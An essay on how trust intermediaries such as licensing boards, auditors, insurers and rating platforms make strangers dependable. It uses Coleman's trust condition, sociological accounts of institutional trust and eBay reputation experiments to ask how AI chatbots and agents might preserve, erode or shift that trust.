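# What happens to institutional trust when AI agents do the work of trust intermediaries

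## What trust intermediaries do and what is being asked about AI

A trust intermediary is a person or body that makes it reasonable for one stranger to depend on another. Medical boards, auditors, universities, courts and newspapers do this work, and much of it has relied on licences and diplomas since the nineteenth century. AI systems have begun to take over parts of it. They answer questions that people used to ask doctors and lawyers, they screen job applicants, and some buy, book or negotiate on a person's behalf. The question is how this affects people's trust in strangers and in the institutions that vouch for them.

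A woman who has just moved to a new city finds a dark mole on her arm. She can book a dermatologist she has never met, or she can photograph the mole and ask a chatbot that night. She has no way to judge the dermatologist's skill. But a medical school examined the dermatologist, a state board issued a licence it can take away, an insurer covers malpractice, and a court will hear the claim if the insurer refuses to pay. The chatbot has a company behind it and, usually, a disclaimer. This choice is now an ordinary one. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that one in four US adults has used AI for health information or advice, and Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) lists getting help with making a diagnosis on their own among people's reasons.

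### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to depend on another party when that party could harm you and you cannot fully check it. This is close to the usual definition in sociology, which *Trust in Social Relations* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook) gives as a willingness to become vulnerable to someone whose actions lie outside one's control. Trust is also specific to a task. *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* (Furlong) adopts Russell Hardin's formula that A trusts B to do X. A patient may trust a dermatologist to examine a mole but not to manage her savings.

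Reliance is acting on someone's or something's output, whether or not you trust it. The patient might follow the chatbot's answer because it is free and available at midnight. Many people seem to rely on AI without trusting it. In PBS's report on why Americans use AI for health guidance, some users had no time for an appointment, some could not afford one and some felt that a doctor had dismissed them. Only about a third of recent users said they trusted the accuracy of the guidance they got.

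A party is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. A patient may distrust a careful doctor and readily trust a fraud. Furlong quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta's warning that strong enough incentives can make even a trustworthy person betray someone's trust, so the patient has to consider the dermatologist's circumstances as well as her character.

Some scholars define trust as a decision rather than a willingness. In *Trust and Institutions*, Bachmann and Inkpen (2007) treat trust as existing only once a person has actually made themselves dependent on someone else. The definition affects which evidence is relevant, because surveys record what people say they are willing to do, while experiments and market records show what they did.

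Philosophers broadly agree that people rely on artefacts as much as they rely on other people, but disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine, according to *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025). *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) repeats the common view that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) gives one candidate for this factor: a patient relies on a doctor when she predicts what he will do, and trusts him when she judges that he ought to do it. A chatbot has no goodwill towards her and no motive to act in her interest, so on that account she can only rely on it. The definition of trust given above is less strict, requiring dependence, possible harm and incomplete checking, and a person who asks a chatbot about a mole can meet all three conditions. Even on the stricter view, it makes sense to ask whether the patient trusts the company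 that runs the chatbot, since a company is made up of people with duties to their customers.

### Coleman's condition for placing trust

The American sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from 1981–82, compared placing trust to placing a bet. The bettor needs to know the chance of winning, the amount to win and the amount to lose. Coleman returned to the subject in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), in a chapter called "Relations of Trust", and Furlong writes out the condition from that later book. It pays to trust if

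p × G > (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance that the other party keeps faith, G is the gain if it does and L is the loss if it does not. Rearranged, the condition is that p must exceed L / (G + L).

Suppose the patient values good care at 100 and bad care at −900 on her own scale. Then p, the probability of good care, must exceed 900 / 1,000, or 0.9, for a visit to be worthwhile. If she guesses that an unknown dermatologist has a 0.8 chance of treating her well, a visit has an expected value of 80 − 180 = −100, and she should stay at home. The dermatologist may in fact be excellent, but because the patient doesn't know that, she misses out on good care and the dermatologist loses her business.

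Coleman distinguished three jobs that a go-between can do here, and each job changes a different part of the calculation.

An **adviser** informs the estimate of p. In Coleman's example, a farmer's hay baler has broken and rain is on the way. A neighbour fetches another farmer, who has never met the first but bales all his hay for just the cost of the fuel, because he knows the neighbour and accepts the neighbour's judgement. Similarly, a friend who works at the hospital might raise the patient's estimate from 0.8 to 0.95. That puts her above the unchanged threshold of 0.9, and the bet is now worth 95 − 45 = 50. Advice is useful when it moves her estimate across the threshold, or far enough from it that she can stop worrying about being wrong. If the advice is bad, the adviser loses only credibility.

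A **guarantor** reduces L. In Coleman's example, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London bank Hambros late on a Friday because he needed £200,000 within half an hour to get his ship out of an Amsterdam yard. Hambros telexed a bank in Amsterdam, which paid the yard at once. The Amsterdam bank would not have lent to the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros to reimburse it, and Hambros trusted the shipowner. If a guarantor covers 800 of the patient's possible loss of 900, her L falls to 100 and her threshold falls to 100 / 200, or 0.5. With her estimate still at 0.8, the bet is now worth 80 − 20 = 60 to her.

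If the true chance of good care is 0.8, the guarantor expects to pay out 0.2 × 800 = 160, but the patient would pay at most 60 for the guarantee. (Coleman's condition assumes that she is indifferent to risk. A patient who fears large losses would pay more, which is how ordinary insurance makes money.) But if the guarantor knows that this dermatologist's chance of providing good care is 0.95, it expects to pay only 40, and any fee between 40 and 60 benefits both sides. So a guarantor generally needs to know more than the patient does, or to have some power over how the dermatologist behaves, because money alone shifts the loss to another party without reducing it.

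An **entrepreneur**, in Coleman's sense, pools many people's trust and places it in others. His political examples are Sam Rayburn and Lyndon Johnson, congressional leaders who could gather many colleagues' votes for a bill that few of them cared about. Each colleague had to judge only Rayburn or Johnson, and could let him judge whoever wanted the bill. The nearest medical case is perhaps a health insurer that collects premiums and chooses which doctors to pay. The patient then needs to estimate p only for the insurer, instead of for every doctor.

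According to Coleman, an intermediary that does this work for many strangers needs a great deal of information about the people it vouches for and a very high reputation among the people it vouches to. He also saw advice go wrong in Columbia University's sociology department in the early 1950s, where professors had little contact with graduate students and a lot with each other. One professor would form a good opinion of a student, a second would adopt it, and the first would then take the second's opinion as confirmation of his own. Students' reputations rose on almost no evidence and collapsed when somebody finally saw their work. A similar worry applies to chatbots, since two people who compare answers from the same model do not have two independent opinions.

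In *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, Möllering (2005) recounts the economist Oliver Williamson's objection that Coleman was describing calculation and should not have called it trust. Möllering partly agrees, because he thinks trust always includes a leap beyond what the evidence supports. Experimental support for Coleman's condition is mixed. In *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta-studies*, Bolle and Kaehler (2006) tested whether people trust more often when the average payoff from trusting is higher. Their survey of earlier experiments did not confirm this, but their own experiment, with a wider range of payoffs, did. In *On the economics and biology of trust*, Ernst Fehr starts from Coleman's definition and concludes that people's beliefs about others' trustworthiness and their attitudes to risk do not fully explain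 when they trust. Coleman's condition therefore does not reliably predict who will trust whom, but it is useful for thinking about AI because it better describes what an intermediary contributes.

### Trust in institutions and institution-based trust

Bachmann and Inkpen insist on distinguishing institution-based trust from trust in institutions. Trust in institutions is confidence in an institution itself, such as the courts or the medical profession. In institution-based trust, someone trusts a stranger because an institution stands behind that stranger. *Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985) gives everyday examples. People buy an appliance from a salesman they have never met because a corporation offers a warranty, and they buy a house from a stranger because the state will enforce the contract. Most buyers hardly think about the state when they do this. Bachmann and Inkpen,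 following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, hold that the law supports this kind of trust best when it stays in the background and both sides are only vaguely aware of the sanctions.

Confidence in an institution can fall while institution-based trust holds. Coleman opened his lecture with American survey answers from 1966 to 1976, when the share of people with "a great deal of confidence" in the people running an institution fell for seven of nine institutions, including medicine. But the question was about the people in charge. A patient may think the medical profession's leaders are greedy and still let a licensed surgeon operate on her. She believes that the licence screens out incompetents and that a court would compensate her for a botched operation, so her low opinion of the leaders has changed neither p nor L in the formula.

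This separation has limits. Möllering points out that an institution nobody trusts cannot be a source of trust in anyone else. Della Giusta, in *A theory of trust based systems of intermediation*, reports a similar claim from Dasgupta, that when people trust the enforcing agency less, they also trust the other party to the deal less. Lewis and Weigert expected people to lose trust in each other as trust in common institutions eroded. Whether this happens in the surgeon's case depends on which belief has weakened. A patient disillusioned with medical politics can still trust her surgeon, but if she comes to think that the board licenses anybody who pays, her trust in the surgeon will weaken too.

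### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot answers questions, and the person who asked still decides what to do. An AI agent acts for someone, called its principal. A chatbot might tell the woman with the mole that it looks worrying and suggest what to ask a doctor. An agent might pick the dermatologist, send over her medical records and pay a deposit. She can ignore a bad answer, but by the time she discovers a bad booking, her records may already be with the wrong clinic.

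A chatbot that comments on dermatologists is an adviser in Coleman's sense. It may do poorly on his requirement of information, because it can know a lot about medicine without knowing whether a particular doctor is careful. If it diagnoses the mole itself, it replaces the dermatologist rather than vouching for one, and the patient needs some reason to trust the chatbot. An agent that commits the money or data of thousands of principals begins to look like an entrepreneur. AI fits the guarantor's role least well, because a guarantor must have something to lose and a software system usually has no assets of its own. A promise to cover the patient's loss therefore has to come from the company behind the system or from an insurer.

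Agents are also unfamiliar to the people and other agents they deal with. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three possible grounds for trusting an agent, depending on the setting. Inside a single organisation, the organisation knows where each agent came from. Among organisations that have signed a common agreement, the agreement binds the agents' principals. In an open market, others can judge an agent only by its behaviour, which is easy to fake. The paper adds that cryptographic standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted public body yet issues and checks such proofs. An agent that does an intermediary's work may therefore need another intermediary to vouch for it.

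### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a health system uses an AI instead of doctors to refer patients to specialists. Three things could happen to the trust that doctors' referrals used to produce.

An AI that makes referrals may preserve patients' trust in specialists they don't know. In that case patients go to these specialists as readily as before, with as much at stake, and their confidence in the profession and its licensing board does not change. They should also go more readily to good specialists than to bad ones. If they accept every referral alike, the AI has preserved their willingness to depend on strangers but lost the information that made it sensible.

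The trust may erode, meaning it falls and no other source of trust replaces it. Patients would cancel appointments, demand extra proof of competence or see only doctors whom their friends know personally. Lower confidence in medicine in surveys would also count, as erosion of trust in the institution, if there was no matching rise elsewhere. Coleman's figures show that confidence in medicine was already declining half a century ago, so to tell whether AI caused a fall, it is useful to compare places where an AI took over the work with similar places where it did not.

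Trust may instead shift from the doctor or the board to the AI system or the company behind it. Growing use is weak evidence of this, because a patient may act on a chatbot's answer to save a fee and a wait, even if she trusts it no more than she did before. Stronger evidence would be that she chooses the chatbot when a doctor is just as cheap and quick, follows the chatbot when the two disagree, or keeps acting on its answers without checking them as the stakes rise.

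Coleman's lecture gives some reason to expect trust to shift. He thought that trust withdrawn in one place tends to reappear in another, as when Poles who had lost faith in the party and the government joined Solidarity in great numbers. His evidence was a handful of striking cases, and he did not look for cases where the withdrawn trust failed to reappear. He did not find the pattern comforting, and he listed Adolf Hitler among those who had gained from it. A shift may leave trust better or worse placed, depending on whether the new holder is trustworthy.

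The outcome may differ across the jobs Coleman describes. A patient might trust a chatbot's advice that a mole needs to be removed but still want a licensed surgeon with malpractice insurance to remove it.

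## 1840 to 1990: credentials, professions and the sociology of trust between strangers

The sociologist Lynne Zucker argued in a 1986 study that Americans in 1840 mostly had personal grounds for trusting the people they did business with, but by 1920 they depended much more on institutions that vouched for strangers. Scholars still use her categories of trust.

### Zucker's three sources of trust

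Process-based trust, in Zucker's terms, comes from past exchanges, either one's own or those one has heard about. A storekeeper gives a farmer credit because the farmer has settled his bill every autumn for ten years. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity. People of the same ethnicity or family background expect to understand a deal in the same way, so a Norwegian immigrant might get credit from a Norwegian storekeeper on his first visit. Institution-based trust comes from formal structures such as professions, associations, banks and legal regulation, and it lets the storekeeper take a cheque from someone he has never met. *Trust*, an encyclopedia entry (Frederiksen, 2017), explains that these kinds of trust differ in reach. A payment record helps the farmer only where people know of it, and shared origins help only among those who share them, while institutions can extend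 trust to strangers in general.

Zucker defined trust as a set of expectations shared by everyone in an exchange. Möllering traces this idea to Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who broke the unspoken rules of everyday situations to see how people reacted. They were surprised and confused, and tried hard to treat the strange behaviour as normal. For Zucker, then, a bank matters less as an enforcer than as a source of common rules. Buyer and seller both know what a cheque is and what the bank will do with it, so neither needs to know much about the other. Coleman, by contrast, valued a guarantor because it would bear the loss.

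According to Shapiro's *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), Zucker attributed the weakening of personal sources of trust to growing cultural diversity from immigration and internal migration, more exchange across long distances and group boundaries, and the rapid growth, failure and turnover of firms. A storekeeper who arrived last year has no ten-year record of who pays their bills, and his customers may come from several countries. When a mill closes, its suppliers can no longer use what they know about how promptly it paid.

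Some sources of trust lay between shared characteristics and formal institutions. Shapiro recounts Max Weber's description of American Protestant sects that investigated a candidate's morals, put him on probation and voted on him before baptism. A member who moved away could use his membership certificate to get credit, even from strangers outside the sect. The certificate worked much like a licence, because people who knew nothing about the man believed the sect had checked him.

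Zucker's history is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody polled Americans about trust in those decades. She argues that migration and business failures should have weakened personal trust, yet the economy kept growing and strangers kept trading, so something else must have made them willing to trade. Professions, banks and regulators expanded at the same time and are obvious candidates. But railways and larger markets would have increased both migration and the demand for accountants, whether or not trust had fallen. People can also trade with strangers without trusting them, for instance by insisting on cash. The case would be stronger if credentials appeared first in the towns and trades with the most newcomers.

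Institutions may also spread for reasons that have little to do with trust. Möllering reports that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that many organisations adopt formal structures because these look legitimate, and do their real work separately.

A respectable institution doesn't automatically win trust for everything it sells. Shapiro takes an example from the sociologist Viviana Zelizer. The Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company began selling life insurance and managing money in trust in 1818. In 1823 it collected $696 for life insurance and almost $70,000 for its trust business. Zelizer's explanation is that the public thought life insurance was a hazardous enterprise. Low sales alone can't show whether people distrusted life insurance or just weren't interested in it, but the contrast suggests that they judged each promise as well as the company making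 it.

Personal trust also survived wherever people could still use it. Shapiro agrees with the sociologist Mark Granovetter that people who have the choice prefer to deal with someone they know, and she gives the family doctor and the neighbourhood mechanic as examples. Knowing someone helps much less at a bank or a pension fund. A customer may have known her banker for years, but the bank lends her savings to people neither of them has met, and it may merge with another bank next month. Institution-based trust probably grew fastest in dealings like these, where customers learn little about the risk from knowing the person at the counter.

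### How a profession makes its members dependable

Suppose a man names a lawyer he hardly knows as executor of his will. He will be dead when she carries it out, so he can't check her work or dismiss her. He depends on arrangements other people have made.

Her training is the earliest of these. Law school taught her the law and gave her teachers years to observe her and fail her if she could not do the work. Shapiro adds that professional schools socialise their students, who absorb the duties of the role along with its skills. The licence lets the client benefit from this scrutiny without repeating it. He only needs to know that a competent board examined her and that her licence is genuine.

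Once she has the job, a code of ethics governs how she uses her freedom. According to Shapiro, such codes require disinterestedness, full and honest disclosure, and competence. The executor must put the heirs' interests before her own, so she may not buy the dead man's house herself at a low price. If she does, the bar can take away her licence and the heirs can sue her. Insurance or a bond can ensure there is money to pay them. For example, when an American court appoints someone to manage the property of a mentally incompetent person, the manager buys a bond worth as much as the whole estate.

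Discipline and liability can work even if nobody ever uses them. A lawyer who expects thirty more years of good earnings would be foolish to risk them for one cheap house, and the client can see this without knowing her character. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons put more weight on shared values. In Frederiksen's summary, he held that patients trust doctors because they share norms and a goal, although patients must also believe that the doctor is competent and honest. The two explanations predict different behaviour when detection is unlikely. A lawyer who is sure that nobody will notice will take the house if she fears only disbarment, but not if she has absorbed the profession's values.

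Competence has a narrow meaning in these codes. Shapiro describes it as following the basic procedures of the role, so a competent professional can still make many mistakes and bad decisions. She cites directors who agreed to sell their company for $688 million after a hasty two-hour meeting, apparently without researching its value. The Delaware Supreme Court found them liable for damages. Directors who had made a proper inquiry and still sold too cheaply would have been much safer from liability. Procedure is easier to check than judgement, so a profession can more credibly promise that its members will follow the right steps than that they will get a good result.

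The contribution of licences and courts is clearest where people have had to manage without them. Cook's *Trust in Society* describes the sociologist Carol Heimer's study of Jane, an organisation that helped American women obtain abortions before *Roe v. Wade* made them legal nationwide in 1973. Many unqualified people were offering abortions, and a woman could hardly complain to a medical board about an illegal operation. So Jane's members questioned each woman afterwards about the doctor's competence and trustworthiness, and used the answers to decide where to send the next. Building process-based trust this way took considerable effort and covered only a small number of doctors. Few licensing boards interview every patient, but a licensing system does some of the same work for everybody at once.

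### Licensing as a monopoly

Shapiro cites the sociologists Magali Larson and Eliot Freidson for the argument that professionalisation is partly a business strategy. By controlling who may enter, the members of an occupation limit competition and win a presumption of trust that other occupations cannot easily claim.

A single rule can serve both purposes. If a board of practising lawyers raises the pass mark of the bar examination, it keeps out some people who would have harmed their clients. It also reduces the supply of lawyers, so those already in practice can charge more and some clients can no longer afford a lawyer. The higher pass mark is therefore weak evidence of what the board wanted. Better evidence is whom the rules exempt, whom the profession punishes and which occupations need a licence at all.

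Critics charge, in Shapiro's summary, that self-regulating bodies act against the worst misconduct of weak and marginal members but may ignore serious abuses by mainstream practitioners and doubtful practices that are standard in the trade. She notes that class, race, ethnicity and gender have often decided who reaches a position of trust. Where they did, credentials preserved the old characteristic-based trust under a neutral name. She also asks why American society restricts entry to medicine and law so heavily but places few limits on who can look after children or own a bank. The lack of limits on child care suggests that danger to the public does not determine which occupations are licensed.

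Defenders reply that outsiders often make worse supervisors. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, whom Shapiro quotes, pointed out that private inspectors are always on site, know more about the particular risks, and can fit their standards to them. The people they inspect are also more likely to trust them and so let them see what is going on. This is a good argument about who should supervise, but it does not show that a profession should decide how many competitors it has. A better defence of limits on entry is that some harm is irreversible. A bad surgeon will eventually get a bad reputation, but too late to help his early patients. High earnings may also protect the public a little, since a practitioner with a lucrative licence has more to lose.

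The two views are largely compatible. Shapiro observes that an occupation can attract customers by policing itself, and its members want to protect their common reputation from wayward colleagues. Even a profession that cares only about income therefore has a reason to expel swindlers whom the public would notice. It has little reason to act against needless operations that heal well, because patients rarely find out that they were needless. Self-interest should then lead professions to behave roughly as the critics describe, acting energetically against scandalous outsiders while tolerating profitable habits. This still gives patients some protection, and they might well be worse off without any licensing.

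### Trust in systems and the people who represent them

People mostly depend on experts they did not choose. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Anthony Giddens gives the example of climbing the stairs in his own house. He knows very little about how the architect and builder did their work, and he knows the building could in principle collapse, but he is not afraid. He relies on what he calls an expert system, a body of technical or professional knowledge that organises part of everyday life (not the computer programs of the same name). Roads, aircraft and medicine are expert systems too.

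Niklas Luhmann began his 1988 essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* by complaining that trust had never been a topic of mainstream sociology. He distinguished trust from what he called confidence. In Giddens's explanation, a person who goes for a Sunday walk without thinking that a car might leave the road and hit him has confidence, and he blames others if it does. A person who buys a used car, knowing that it may be a dud and that she could have bought a new one, trusts the seller, and she must partly blame herself if the car turns out to be bad.

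Luhmann also described trust in systems, with money as his main example. Someone who accepts a banknote assumes that the monetary system works and does not need to trust any particular person in it. According to Möllering, Luhmann explained that people can do this because they have used money many times without trouble, suppose that everybody else trusts it too, and believe that experts maintain controls inside the system. Since nobody could understand the whole system, people need to trust only that the controls work.

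Giddens thought Luhmann had tied trust too closely to conscious choice. People trust expert systems continuously, mostly without deciding to, partly because they have few alternatives. Someone who dislikes fluoridated water can buy bottled water or move house, but hardly anyone gives up piped water altogether. Giddens also suggested that schools prepare people for this kind of trust. Children learn science as near-certain first principles, and only those who study it for years discover how much scientists dispute, so most people leave school with a general respect for technical knowledge. He thought people were also sceptical of it, and cited the stock figure of the mad scientist as one example.

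Laypeople sometimes meet the people who run an expert system, at what Giddens called access points. There, "faceless" trust in a body of knowledge depends on "facework", the signs of integrity that people look for when they are together. A passenger on a bumpy flight who cannot inspect the engines can still see that the cabin crew are calm. Giddens thought this studied calm was probably as important for reassuring her as any number of safety statistics. He thought a judge's gravity and a doctor's solemn manner worked in the same way, reassuring the layperson about both the individual and the knowledge that the layperson lacks.

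Professionals also control what laypeople see, which Giddens described using the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between frontstage and backstage. Surgeons work behind closed doors partly to concentrate, but also because patients would trust them less if they knew how much error and luck were involved. An access point can therefore produce more trust than the facts support. A pilot's calm is some evidence that a flight is safe, but a fraud can easily learn to appear calm.

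Access points are also where a system can lose people's trust. In Giddens's examples, a woman repeatedly let down by heating engineers learns to repair the heating herself, and an investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice moves his savings into a credit account. Each leaves one part of an expert system, but neither can easily leave the monetary system or stop depending on engineers. Bad experiences may therefore leave people cynical and resigned but still using the service. Giddens did not estimate how often a bad encounter damages trust in the whole system.

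### Who guards the guardians

Luhmann's reassurance that experts maintain the controls raises the question of who controls the experts, which Shapiro made the centre of her article. It concerns people who must depend on strangers to act for them and cannot direct, watch or judge what those strangers do. On their own, such people can refuse to deal, spread their risks, stick to people they know or write a detailed contract. These defences are limited. Nobody can negotiate a contract with the company that purifies their water, and many clients hire an expert because they don't know what to put in the contract.

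Bodies that Shapiro calls guardians of trust therefore imitate these defences for large numbers of people. Rules of procedure replace the contract a client cannot write, licensing boards and inspectors replace personal acquaintance, and insurers spread the risk. But the public cannot direct, watch or judge the guardians any more than it can the people they police.

A shareholder cannot inspect a company's accounts herself, because opening them to everyone would reveal the company's secrets to competitors, so she relies on an auditor. But the company pays the auditor, and Shapiro notes that one client may provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue. The firm could lose that client if it honestly reported problems. A government regulator can check the auditor, but its staff may lack the resources to find a well-hidden fraud, may hope to work in the industry later or, in a few cases,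 may take bribes.

She might ask for insurance instead, which would at least pay her if everybody else failed, but she then has to trust that the insurer will have the money when she claims. Shapiro describes swindlers who exploited this wish for security by telling investors that an insurance company protected their money. The insurer was a shell with no assets, often run by the swindlers or their associates, and its logo closely resembled that of the federal agency that insures bank deposits. To avoid such a trap the shareholder needs a regulator of insurers, whom she must also trust, and Shapiro answers the question of who guards the guardians with "Trust does."

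Taken literally, the argument would mean that every check needs another check forever, but people do not live that way. Luhmann did not think the regress was infinite. Möllering explains the difference between Luhmann and Shapiro by saying that the spiral continues only if people answer every doubt with another control. At some point they accept that the system seems to work, which is the leap Möllering finds in all trust. The leap explains how people stop asking for more checks, but not whether they have stopped at a sensible point.

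One reason to stop adding layers of checking is that each layer leaves fewer frauds for the next to find. Suppose 50 companies in 1,000 falsify their accounts and auditors catch 80 per cent of them, leaving 10. An inspector who rechecks the accounts and catches 80 per cent of the remaining frauds finds 8 and leaves 2. A second inspector with the same success rate would find 1.6 on average. If each layer costs as much as preventing five frauds is worth, the first inspector is worth paying for and the second is not, even though two frauds remain.

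This calculation assumes that each checker can find what the last one missed. An inspector who reads only the auditor's files may be deceived by the same false invoices and find almost nothing. Shapiro saw in real systems that overlapping guardians may catch one another's failures, but that a single failure can set off others where the guardians depend on one another. Two independent checks may protect the shareholder better than five that use the same records.

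Guardians can also check one another instead of forming a hierarchy with an unguarded one at the top. Shapiro's list of guardians in the American stock market of the 1980s included company boards, stock exchanges, auditors, state and federal regulators, insurers, and lawyers eager to sue. Their interests differ. A lawyer can earn a fee by exposing a false audit, and an insurer that misses the fraud may have to pay the claim. Someone who profits from finding a fraud, or loses money by overlooking it, needs less supervision than someone who merely has a duty to look. Conflicting interests therefore reduce the layers of supervision needed, but they cannot remove the need for trust, since the shareholder must still believe that the courts are honest.

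Trust often rests on personal acquaintance again near the top of the chain. Shapiro observes that associations representing many clients have closer and longer-lasting ties to the people they monitor than any single client could have. Giddens notes that professionals travel long distances to meet colleagues in person and renew their trust in one another. Process-based trust among a few hundred insiders may thus support institution-based trust among millions of outsiders. But inspectors who grow familiar with the people they inspect may come to see things their way.

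Controls can also damage the service they protect. Doctors who fear lawsuits may order unnecessary tests. Firms that rotate their staff to break up conspiracies lose experience. Shapiro quotes the sociologist Donald Cressey, who told a conference of accountants that strict enough controls would greatly reduce embezzlement but that "very little business would be done". Rules strict enough to prevent all abuse also leave experts little room to use the judgement that clients hire them for.

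Shapiro acknowledged that her account was general. She collected many cases in which guardians failed, but she did not estimate how often they fail, and she remarked that people with the chance to abuse trust do so surprisingly rarely. Her regress shows that no arrangement of guardians can make trust unnecessary, but judging whether a particular arrangement works requires evidence about that arrangement.

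### Five functions of an intermediary

These accounts can be reduced to five functions. Anyone or anything that replaces an intermediary must perform each function or leave it to someone else. Medicine illustrates all five. Suppose the woman with the dark mole chooses the dermatologist, who removes the mole and sends it to a laboratory.

The medical school and the licensing board vouch for the dermatologist's competence, but the patient learns little from the licence about whether the doctor is careful this year. Recent patients may know things that a licence does not show, as the case of Jane suggests.

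The dermatologist must also act loyally, which means serving the patient's interests where they conflict with her own. If she earns a fee for every mole she removes, she has a reason to remove harmless ones. Competence doesn't protect the patient from this, because a skilled doctor can perform a needless operation perfectly. The code of ethics forbids needless operations, and the patient can check the advice by getting a second opinion from a doctor who will earn nothing from the operation.

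A malpractice insurer covers the patient's loss if the dermatologist is negligent. In Cook's account, Heimer distinguishes reducing uncertainty about other people from reducing vulnerability to them, and she regards insurance as an especially effective way to manage vulnerability. Insurance can pay for further treatment and lost earnings, though it can't undo the harm of a missed melanoma. It can also make insured people careless. Shapiro reports that some writers expected this laxity, while others pointed out that insurers inspect their customers' work, set standards and charge less to those with good records.

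Being answerable means that an identifiable person has to explain what happened and can suffer for it. The dermatologist must keep records and give reasons to a board or a court, and she can lose her licence. This is different from covering the loss. An insurer may settle a claim quickly without the patient ever learning why the doctor missed the melanoma. A board may strike off a doctor, and the patient may still receive no compensation.

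To a patient, the dermatologist represents the medical system. She cannot assess the research behind the diagnosis, but she can see whether the dermatologist listens, looks closely at the mole and answers her questions without irritation. If the visit goes badly, she may stay away the next time a mole changes. A good manner makes her more willing to accept treatment, whether or not she needs it.

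## 1995 to 2022: ratings and platforms as trust intermediaries

eBay opened in 1995, and its customers began to buy from people who had no shop, no licence and no neighbours to ask about them. Economists had reason to think such a market would fail. As Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, explain, buyers who can't tell careful sellers from careless ones offer low prices to both, the careful sellers leave, and the market shrivels. Yet eBay grew, and Airbnb and Uber later persuaded people to take bigger risks by sleeping in a stranger's flat or getting into a stranger's car.

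### Replacing the licence and the guarantor

Suppose a man books a flat in Lisbon from a host he has never met. The website shows him 140 reviews by earlier guests. Like the questions that Jane's members asked, these reviews turn one customer's experience into evidence for the next. They are more up to date than a licence, but guests can only report what they notice, and they probably won't check the gas boiler as an inspector would.

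An identity check makes the host answerable, much as a doctor is answerable to a medical board that can strike her off because it knows who she is. A platform can exclude a dishonest host only if he can't come back under another name. Early eBay had little protection against this. Anyone could register again, with a score of zero and, for the first 30 days, a sunglasses icon beside the name. Resnick and colleagues point out that buyers therefore have to treat all newcomers somewhat badly, including honest ones, since otherwise a cheat would lose nothing by starting again.

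The order of search results works like a referral, which makes the platform an adviser in Coleman's sense. A doctor's code of ethics forbids her to refer a patient to whoever pays her most. A platform that earns commission or sells advertising has a similar conflict of interest, and none of the devices described here removes it.

Platforms act as guarantors when they hold payments or give refunds. On early eBay, buyers normally paid first, and few people used the escrow services that would have held the money until the goods arrived. eBay now refunds buyers whose goods never arrive or don't match the description. Airbnb holds the guest's money until after check-in, so a host who advertises a flat that doesn't exist gets nothing.

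Coleman's condition shows how much a refund can lower the trust a buyer needs. Suppose a used camera costs £100 and is worth £120 to the buyer if it works. She gains £20 if the seller is honest and loses £100 if he isn't, so she should buy only if she puts the chance of honesty above 100 / 120, or 0.83. If the platform will refund the price, and she loses only £10 worth of time and trouble on a bad purchase, the threshold falls to 10 / 30, or 0.33, and she can sensibly buy from someone she knows almost nothing about.

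### What a good rating is worth

Sellers with better ratings may also take better photographs, answer emails faster and own better goods, so their higher prices don't show what the rating itself is worth. Resnick and colleagues tried to isolate the rating's value in an experiment on eBay, where one of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards under an identity with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under that identity and which to sell under one of seven new identities with no history. The paired lots had the same starting price but went on sale in different weeks, and he gave every buyer the same service.

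The researchers dropped two pairs because of a pricing mistake. In the remaining pairs, the established identity sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new identities sold 56 per cent. The established identity did better in 81 pairs and worse in 58, with 59 ties. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established identity 8.1 per cent more than the new ones. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 18 per cent, and the goods were cheap, with a median starting price of $9.99.

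An 8 per cent premium is large given how rarely buyers complained. If a buyer is indifferent to risk and loses everything when a seller cheats, she should pay an established seller 8 per cent more only if she thinks an unknown seller is about 7 percentage points more likely to cheat. But in one day of eBay sales in 1999, only 0.71 per cent of purchases from sellers with short, clean records led to a neutral or negative rating. Buyers may have disliked risk, or suspected that many bad purchases never showed up in the ratings.

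The researchers then used fictitious accounts to give some of the new sellers one or two negative ratings. Across 35 more pairs of lots, this made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay. Buyers had reason to pay less, because in the 1999 data sellers with short records and one earlier blemish caused trouble in 2.5 per cent of sales, more than three times the rate for those without one. A sample of 35 pairs could easily miss a modest effect, but eBay's display may also explain the result. It showed only positives minus negatives, so a seller with 12 positives and one negative appeared as 11, and a buyer had to click to learn more. One earlier study that Resnick and colleagues review found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

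Across more than a hundred studies of online markets, better-rated sellers on average sell more and charge more, although the effect is small and varies widely. *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets* (2023), a thesis built on meta-analyses and laboratory experiments, argues that a small price premium need not mean that ratings have failed. If a rating system drives out most cheats, buyers have less reason to pay extra for a highly rated seller. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the premium hard to interpret, because buyers who ignored ratings would also pay no premium.

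Kuwabara used online experiments that imitated market transactions to test whether peer ratings make people worse at trusting strangers without them, and found that ratings tended to strengthen trust in strangers. Earlier research had found that contracts can do harm of this kind. When an experimenter imposes contracts and then removes them, people trust less than if there had never been any.

### How ratings fail

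Ratings tend to rise over time, which makes them less informative. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had become much more positive in five online marketplaces. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards, though better service could also explain some of the increase.

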